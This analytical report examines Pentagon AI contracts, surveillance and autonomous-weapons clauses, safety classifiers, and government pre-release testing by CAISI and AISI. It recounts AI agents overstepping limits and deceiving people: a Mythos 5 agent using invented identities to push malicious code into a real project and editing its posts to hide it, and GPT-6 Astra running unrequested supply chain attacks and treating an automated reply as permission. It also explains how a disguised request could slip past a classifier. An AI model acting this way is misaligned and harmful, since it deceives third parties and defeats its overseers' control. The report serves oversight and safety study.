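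OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The only dated reference is to a Pentagon directive of 25 January 2023, which the contract cites for the testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The wording on human control includes no date. "Applicable" law would ordinarily mean the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model. An unpublished clause may freeze the rules as OpenAI says, but the company has not pointed to one.

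### What counts as intentional surveillance

The February surveillance terms were weak. They prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which suggested that monitoring under some constraint was acceptable. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that the reference to private information also left the Pentagon free to use personal data it had bought from brokers.

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told a member of the public that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* showed she was wrong. A declassified 2022 US intelligence report describes the Defense Department collecting such data, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers defended buying Americans' location records without a warrant.

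The March revision is an improvement because it explicitly covers purchased data and no longer requires surveillance to be "mass" or "unconstrained" before the ban applies. Deliberately tracking one American inside the country would now be a breach. Read literally, the ban is broader than the one Anthropic had refused to give up.

However, the ban applies only when the system is "intentionally" used for such surveillance, and the sentence explaining it refers to "deliberate" tracking. This wording exempts honest mistakes, such as when an analyst loads a file without knowing that it contains Americans' data. It could also exempt the much larger practice of what intelligence agencies call incidental collection, in which they target a foreigner and pick up Americans' messages in the process. The agency knows this will happen, but it can say that the Americans were not its target.

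An unnamed former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card". The Intercept noted that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2013 that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the agency routinely collected vast quantities of such data.

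Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, objected to the word "surveillance" because he doubted that the Pentagon would apply it to a language model compiling files on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson isn't a neutral observer, since he co-founded Public First, a super PAC (a political fundraising group) that supports AI safety regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic. But his reading is plausible, because the published clauses do not define surveillance, tracking or monitoring. In the revision's favour, an ordinary reader would probably call a file on a person's movements "tracking", even if the data came from an existing database.

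OpenAI answers that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and never planned to use the models for it. That may be true of the officials OpenAI negotiated with, but that assurance does little to settle a disagreement over whether a particular programme counts as surveillance.

Carson also did not believe that the contract excludes Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA, since analysts would want the models for the war with Iran. OpenAI says that the Pentagon "affirmed" this exclusion and that serving those agencies would require a new agreement. Neither of the two clauses OpenAI published in March contains the exclusion. It is unclear whether the exclusion would cover intelligence staff in the Army or Navy, who do similar work outside those agencies.

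Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract". He thought OpenAI might know that its red lines were empty, or might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but later told one questioner, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." An OpenAI spokesperson sent The Intercept only links to earlier statements by Sam Altman. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

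Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a classified contract secret, such as the names of networks and programmes. Those reasons are weak when applied to a definition of surveillance, and OpenAI has already published individual clauses.

### Cloud hosting, the safety stack and cleared staff

OpenAI relies more on its technical arrangements than on the contract. It argues that other developers loosened their models' safeguards for national security customers and then relied on usage policies. This is a largely fair description of Claude Gov.

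Cloud-only hosting means OpenAI's models run in data centres and not on "edge" devices such as drones, vehicles or laptops in the field. SiliconANGLE reports that the agreement itself contains this limit. OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device.

That is too strong, because cloud hosting makes only some autonomous weapons impractical. A drone needs a model on board if it must react within a fraction of a second or keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio. But a system in a data centre could choose targets from satellite images and send coordinates to drones an hour before they strike.

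Hosting a model in a cloud also does not guarantee that OpenAI can see what happens there. Claude Gov ran on Amazon's infrastructure, yet Anthropic could not read any of the prompts. If OpenAI is right, its deployment differs because it also runs the safety stack.

OpenAI calls the layers of protection in and around a model its "safety stack". It says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, will not supply models without safety training, and can run and update classifiers to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had asked the company for "minimal refusal rates".

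OpenAI lists these powers as part of the agreement, and they may well be in it, but none of the published clauses grants them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how they fit with the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, either OpenAI's discretion or the Pentagon's right must be limited. Because the Pentagon checks new software before it is installed, OpenAI might also wait weeks to install a better classifier that took a day to write.

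The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic makes this arrangement legally risky for OpenAI, because OpenAI also advertises that it can enforce its limits by technical means. The Pentagon agreed to the arrangement, so there is no dispute at present, but OpenAI might lose if one arose.

The last protection is OpenAI's promise that engineers with clearances would work alongside the government, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI did not say how many there would be, which logs they could read or whether they could stop anything. An engineer whose job is to help a unit get more out of the model is also poorly placed to police that unit.

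Even so, cleared researchers could be the most valuable part of the agreement. If they can examine faulty answers, OpenAI can learn about deception or unauthorised actions by its model and correct these problems in the next version. The Pentagon has more reason to cooperate because this benefit does not depend on catching officials in a breach.

### What a classifier could detect

Suppose the military has bought a data broker's file of locations for 40,000 phones near a protest in Ohio. An officer uploads the file and asks the model to work out where each owner lives. A classifier should flag this request easily because it names an American place, contains location data and involves identifying people.

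If the officer replaced the column headings with A, B and C and asked the model to group points that recur at night, the request would look like an ordinary logistics problem. A classifier that checked the coordinates against a map might notice that they are in Ohio, but one that read only the words would probably miss this. The officer could then use other software to match the groups to names, so the model would never process a name.

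The classifier also lacks facts that decide whether a request is allowed, because the prompt may not include them. For example, the same file might contain the positions of the Army's own trucks, a court may have approved the search, or the person in question may be a foreigner using an American phone.

Autonomous weapons raise a similar difficulty. A person may study the model's list of targets for an hour, or a program may pass it straight to a launcher, and the text could be identical in both cases. Timing would help distinguish them, because nobody is reading the answers if the next command always follows two seconds later. But to measure that delay, OpenAI would need records from the system that receives the answers as well as from its own model.

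False alarms would be a burden too. Suppose military users send a million requests a day, and ten of these break the surveillance clause. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other requests would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine would be real. Cleared staff would have to read more than 100 flagged requests to find one breach, and would often need to ask the unit that sent the request for its legal authority.

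The reviewers could do better by looking for patterns across requests. A surveillance programme would probably produce many similar requests from the same few accounts, while honest mistakes would be scattered across the force. Finding these patterns requires a safety stack that stores requests and compares them over time, and OpenAI has not said whether its stack does this on classified networks. Classifiers are therefore likely to be good at catching careless or blatant misuse, but much worse at catching a unit that has its lawyers' approval and knows what the classifier looks for.

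### Who would learn of a breach

If OpenAI runs the classifiers, an alert would presumably go first to its cleared staff. They could ask the unit to explain the request, and could complain to more senior officials. They could not lawfully give the details to colleagues who lack clearance, and even a cleared executive might not be allowed to know about the programme. OpenAI's post does not name anybody outside the company and the Pentagon who would be told about the alert.

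The complaint might not get far inside the Pentagon either. The Intercept cites a CNBC report that Altman told his staff Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. The former Pentagon official asked whether a one-star general could report serious misuse without Hegseth moving him to another job.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and that it does not expect this to happen. Termination would also cut off units that had obeyed the rules and might interrupt work during a war, so OpenAI would probably use it only for a flagrant breach. After the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI also has reason to fear retaliation from the Pentagon. A right to suspend one account or one kind of use would be easier to exercise, but OpenAI has not claimed such a right in the terms it has published.

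OpenAI's contract gives more weight to the government's own view of the law than Anthropic's position does, but by OpenAI's account its technical access is far better. If that access is real, it matters more than the difference in legal terms, because a ban that the developer cannot check depends entirely on the customer's honesty. A reviewer who can read some of the prompts has at least a chance of noticing a breach. However, the only evidence of OpenAI's access so far is the company's description of its own contract, while Anthropic's lack of access is documented in a court order.

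### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. TechSpot, a technology news site, also lists Oracle.

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which provides xAI's Grok) supply models whose weights they normally keep private. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the secure data centres where models run, so some of them may hold logs that a model's developer never sees. Nvidia and Reflection work on models that customers can download and change.

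Reflection seems an odd choice because it had not released any model when the Pentagon announced the deal, so there was no system card or history of public use. The Pentagon may have tested unreleased models privately, or may have signed early to have another American supplier later. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* notes that Reflection's investors include 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The investment doesn't show favouritism, but it is a reason to want to see the selection documents.

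The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. This is sensible after its trouble in replacing Claude, and it fits the advice of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that governments should buy critical AI from several companies. But each company brings its own terms and safeguards. If one model refuses an official's request, the official can try another, so the least restrictive model may end up determining what officials can do on the whole network.

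Several of the companies said their products would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot. The Pentagon replied that such uses would be illegal and that the companies should trust its oversight. The claim that autonomous weapons would be illegal is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's contract, which cites a directive on how to test AI in autonomous systems before the Pentagon deploys them.

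There is little public evidence about Google's terms. A single unnamed source told Reuters in the week of the announcement that Google had signed a deal for classified use of its models. The Straits Times version of the report includes no terms on safety filters, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon can switch them off or require Google to loosen them. Google DeepMind's framework would still require a review of the remaining risk if the model had reached a critical capability level.

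Newer AI companies told Reuters that the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer before the dispute with Anthropic. The companies have an interest in presenting themselves as ready, and Republic World's version of the Reuters report does not explain which checks the Pentagon shortened.

A good argument for the faster process is that a model that waits 18 months will be well behind the public version when it arrives, with faults that the developer may already have corrected elsewhere. If updates also move faster, a classified network can get a safety fix sooner. But some checks take time. Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that appeared only in long tasks, and three months leaves little time to test a model in realistic military work, correct it and test it again. The Pentagon could reduce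 this problem by approving a model for low-risk tasks first and widening its permissions later.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's largest deployment, GenAI.mil, is on an unclassified network. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By 1 May, more than 1.3 million of them had used it. In a February post, OpenAI called it a platform "used by 3 million" people, but that is roughly the number allowed to use it.

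ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). OpenAI had announced its version, now called ChatGPT Mil, on 9 February, so it took nearly seven months to reach users. This suggests that the new speed does not extend to every product. Staff use ChatGPT Mil mainly for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

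OpenAI says that data from GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and does not train its "public or commercial" models. This wording does not rule out using the data to train a model made only for the government. Keeping the data there also means that reports of bad answers do not automatically reach the people who improve the ordinary ChatGPT, although the Pentagon could pass them on.

The GenAI.mil portal has more than a million users, so it is much more likely than a small classified project to reveal common faults. Soldiers who use it to draft purchasing documents will notice invented regulations or figures, but they are unlikely to discover how a model behaves when it ranks targets. If the Pentagon uses the same models on classified networks, it can learn something from the portal, but it still needs to test them separately for secret work.

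Shortly before xAI won its Pentagon contract in July 2025, an update led its chatbot Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". Albon reports that xAI introduced a government product line, Grok for Government, right after the contract became public.

By August 2026, Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, the level for sensitive unclassified data. The clearance covers whether the computing environment protects information, not whether Grok gives accurate answers, treats people fairly or stays within its instructions. It is much less clear which behavioural tests the government version passed. A good test would include the prompts that led to trouble in 2025 and would be repeated after every update, because an update caused that trouble.

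### Open-weight models

Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of open-weight models designed for agents. Users of an open-weight model receive its trained parameters, so they can run and change it without the developer's help. The Pentagon can copy Nemotron to a sealed network, retrain it on secret documents and connect it to other software without telling Nvidia.

The developer then has no technical control. It receives no prompts, cannot block an account and cannot force an update. The holder can train the model to stop refusing requests. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Nvidia would not know about a breach on a classified network unless someone told it. Cloud-only hosting offers no protection either, because the holder can copy a small enough model onto a drone.

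Physically, the o3 weights at Los Alamos are in a similar position.

| | OpenAI's Pentagon cloud, by its own account | o3 at Los Alamos | Open-weight model on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | OpenAI decides | Delivered with the model; rules on retraining unknown | The customer can remove them |
| Classifiers | OpenAI runs and updates them | Unknown | Only if the customer installs them |
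| Monitoring of use | OpenAI says it can verify its red lines | OpenAI promised to review use cases; access to logs unknown | Only the customer can do it |
| Replacing a faulty model | OpenAI can supply a new version, subject to government checks | The laboratory would have to install it | The customer decides whether to get a new version |

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source," according to TechSpot. His argument is strong for a military customer. With an open model, the Pentagon can test the exact version it will use for as long as it likes, examine its internal activity and keep it unchanged. The supplier cannot withdraw it during a war. Independent researchers can also study the public version and publish faults that a closed supplier might keep quiet.

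This addresses much of what the Pentagon said it feared about Anthropic. The fear of hidden behaviour remains, because nobody can yet read a model's billions of parameters and list everything it will do. Attackers can also study the public weights to find prompts that defeat the model.

Openness also helps less once the Pentagon retrains the model, because outsiders can test only the public version. If researchers found a dangerous fault in the public Nemotron, Nvidia could publish a corrected model the same day, but the Pentagon would have to notice the correction, repeat its retraining on the new version, test the result and replace every copy it had made.

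## Government testers with access before release

Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), test frontier models before the public can use them. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and at least AISI can test models with fewer safeguards than customers get.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's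 *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

AISI's agreements are voluntary too. In 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI has since announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft that includes tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

The access a developer gives testers seems to depend on the test. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, so that testers could learn how it worked before attacking the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that looked harmless at first. When combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over the computer session about half the time.

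AISI can also switch off a developer's cyber classifiers. The evidence that CAISI has similar access is weaker. Doolpa (2026), a little-known site, cites reports that developers will give CAISI versions with their guardrails disabled. Switching classifiers off is sensible when the aim is to measure what a model can do, because classifiers can hide abilities that become usable if someone later bypasses them. To measure how well the classifiers work, testers need a second test with them on.

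### Whether the testers can delay a deployment

A voluntary agreement gives a tester little power to hold back a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, added a voluntary waiting period. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to devise a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. It asks participating developers to give the government access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

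The 30 days therefore come before even a restricted deployment, so officials could examine a model like Mythos Preview before its first corporate partners used it. But Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or clearance. A company that takes part may delay its release by a month, and the order gives no agency the power to forbid that release if the tests go badly.

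The government has stronger tools elsewhere. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but those controls came after release and did not depend on CAISI's agreements.

Outsiders can check very little of the new process. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the testing framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the framework was still unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation also found no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

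The government has a fair case for keeping the test secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. It has a much weaker case for keeping secret the criteria for choosing which companies get early access. The NSA's role is also awkward because the agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview. That experience should make the agency's judgment better informed, but it also gives the agency a reason to want such models available.

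AISI's access has been less certain. In September, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote in a letter published that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped its request (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*).

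Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that month that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the government did not name every model, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

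### Who publishes the findings

AISI publishes many of its results under its own name, including ones that embarrass developers or AISI itself. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to a November Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Congress began asking about this in August. The centre, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence" and is shortened to CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's budget.

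It also has no permanent head. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would not benefit from the extra money if the results stayed secret.

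Silence from CAISI matters most for models that only partners or agencies can use, because outsiders cannot run their own tests on them later.

Developers publish some government findings themselves and choose where to put them. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra left out unfavourable independent results that were in the model's system card. A customer who read only the announcement would have thought Astra better behaved than those results suggest.

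### Mythos Preview in a simulated company network

In April, AISI tested how far Mythos Preview could get in an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI built a simulated company network and divided the attack into 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. It gave the model network access and told it to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

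In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. It also completed a second network, based on industrial control systems, in three of ten runs, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The April version had never completed that network.

The change from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely. If Anthropic gave its partners the newer version, they had a stronger model than the one AISI had described a month earlier, which is a good reason to repeat tests during a restricted deployment.

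These results apply fairly directly to the access Anthropic's partners had, because the company's cyber probes recorded their requests without blocking them. Someone who stole a partner's login might have got similar help. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

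A harder test published on 1 December partly answers that question for newer models. AISI built a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in, then tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's record suggests a true success rate above roughly 78% under these conditions. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

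But a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had turned off one of Windows's main password protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The result is good evidence of what Astra can do once inside such a network, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI's vetted security customers can do with it, because their version still blocks the most dangerous requests.

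### Nineteen actions on the live internet

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of 122 test runs by AISI took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them. It had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and had left internet access on so that the models could download tools.

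In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

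Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The setup also made the models more likely to misbehave. Errors in some prompts made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

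He is right about the precautions, and AISI has largely accepted the criticism. But classifiers are separate from the model, so switching them off does not teach it to deceive anyone. Some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. That is evidence of a fault in the model's training, and it matters for Mythos 5's approved customers because they get fewer blocks than the public. This evidence can't show how often the fault would appear at a bank or power company that gave the model clear limits and monitored it.

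Government testing is a restricted deployment, and these runs had fewer protections than most. Nobody was monitoring them live. AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of noticing.

AISI has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it ran the test it published in December with the internet off. It also planned for METR to review the incident. OpenAI, which had its own reasons for caution after the Hugging Face break-in, said in August that it would recommend security controls to the outside bodies testing Astra. These measures make the tests somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker has internet access, but that seems justified while the models sometimes attack uninvolved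 third parties.

### Astra's unrequested attacks in a simulation

In its next study, AISI looked for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where it could do no harm. Before Astra's public release, AISI gave the model security tasks with its cyber classifiers off and counted how often it attacked software outside the scope of the test. Astra completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

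Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra did this less reliably but still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks. Customers who leave agents running overnight, or connect them to software that answers automatically, would not have that protection.

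Astra had behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, but OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right. One of OpenAI's tests imitated the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra may have learned to behave well in similar situations without learning the general rule. AISI's scenario was different enough to show the gap. This is the best argument in the 2026 results for letting outsiders test a model before anyone relies on it, since a developer is likely to test hardest for the failures it already knows about.

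The 29.2% is still not an estimate for real use. Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, which could have made its behaviour worse because nothing seemed to be at stake, or better because the situation looked like a test. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block these attacks. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt them outside a simulation. Customers with looser cyber settings have reason to take that possibility seriously, although OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions still covers most of their work.

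### Models for classified work

None of these studies involved a model tuned for classified use. The titles and summaries on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 do not mention one either, though a British body would be unlikely to announce a test of a secret American model. AISI's results for Mythos or Astra cannot substitute for such a test, because retraining can change how a model behaves.

CAISI could be better placed to do this, as an American body with a national security role, but its agreements centre on models that are heading for public release. A model that goes only to an agency may never have the planned public release that normally prompts testing. The NSA's classified benchmark measures skill at cyberattacks, but a government customer also needs to know whether its version of a model deceives its operators or exceeds its instructions.

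Anthropic has worked with US nuclear officials in a classified setting on a safeguard for ordinary users. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a top secret environment in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it and the agency had developed together to distinguish dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The officials supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to read. Anthropic said the classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous questions in a test on artificial prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

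A perfect score on a small set of harmless prompts doesn't show that false alarms are rare. With 200 prompts, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms per million harmless questions. The method is more interesting than the score because officials turned secret knowledge into a description that uncleared engineers could use. An agency could describe Claude Gov's faults to Anthropic in much the same way. The classifier would be of limited use to weapons scientists because their legitimate questions would repeatedly trigger it.

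### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. CAISI and AISI usually see a model for a limited time near the end of its development, whereas an embedded evaluator could follow it through training and internal use. Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos Preview missed faults that appeared only in its employees' later work. An evaluator who stayed through the following weeks would have had a much better chance of seeing them.

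The value of these pledges for government versions depends on access that a developer may not have. At Anthropic, an evaluator could compare Claude Gov's training and test results with those of the public model if the company included Claude Gov in the evaluation and the evaluator could see any secret material. That would be much better than an announcement that gives no results. But the evaluator could not read the Pentagon's prompts, because Anthropic cannot read them either.

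OpenAI says its cleared staff take part in its classified deployment, so an evaluator there might see more. The evaluator would need a clearance and the Pentagon's consent, and might be forbidden to publish their findings. They could still report a fault to OpenAI's cleared engineers, but they could assure the public that the company had fixed it only if the Pentagon let them publish at least a general finding.

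## The lawsuit for the Pentagon's AI contracts and other routes of outside oversight

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records and sue if the agency withholds them. People without a clearance can use it to read at least some of the paperwork behind a classified deployment. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained this way, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). The pages cover the agreements the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 and later amendments to them.

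Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and most concern building prototypes. Only one contract, OpenAI's, covers deployment on classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

### What the contracts ask of the companies

All four agreements have a clause on information sharing. The companies could receive test datasets based on the Pentagon's tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for future uses of AI. In return, they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform. Their engineers and policy experts would also join tabletop exercises, in which people act out an imagined crisis.

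The test datasets are probably the most useful for safety, because a developer could use them to look for conditional misalignment without seeing any live requests. But the clause lists what a company may receive, and it is unclear what the Pentagon handed over.

Anthropic did not learn everything from the briefings. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

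The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers from upcoming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the risks of their own products. She added that their forecasts so far have been based on little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race.

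The company that trained a model has a conflict of interest, but it is often the first to learn how the model fails, as Anthropic was with early versions of Mythos Preview, so the Pentagon should ask it. The forecasts would do harm mainly if they replaced independent tests, and there is some reason to worry that they will. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four awards had allowed. She also said the Pentagon had halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new systems work under realistic conditions.

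OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to help government staff install and use the system. These engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. This supports OpenAI's public statement that its engineers would work alongside the government, but the clause as reported covers helping users, not checking on them.

The part about checking may be in a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section could give OpenAI the control over safeguards that it claims to have, or it could leave oversight to the Pentagon. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is only weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks.

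All four contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the companies' promises about autonomous weapons, but the phrase is too vague to support that conclusion. It could mean an armed drone, a supply truck or a software agent that fills in forms.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One released document, labelled P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement. OpenAI's duties under it include the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". According to Biddle, the document defines mission models as ones that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government appear to agree to the contents of an expanded P00003 in a separate document signed on 6 February 2026.

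The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the pages it received is marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the P00003 with this clause was the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Some days after the first reversal, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

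OpenAI's denial is more specific than the Pentagon's. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's statement would still be true if an earlier signed version, since replaced, had contained the phrase, but Evans's would not.

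It is fairly well established that the Pentagon wanted the clause, because OpenAI itself says so. The two sides clearly signed something about P00003 on 6 February, but it is not known whether the text they signed contained the phrase. The denials are probably right, since OpenAI would be taking a large risk by lying about a document that a court could order released. But the government's lawyer first said the opposite, and either party could settle the question by publishing the relevant page. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the promised version, and no later court filing seems to have resolved the matter.

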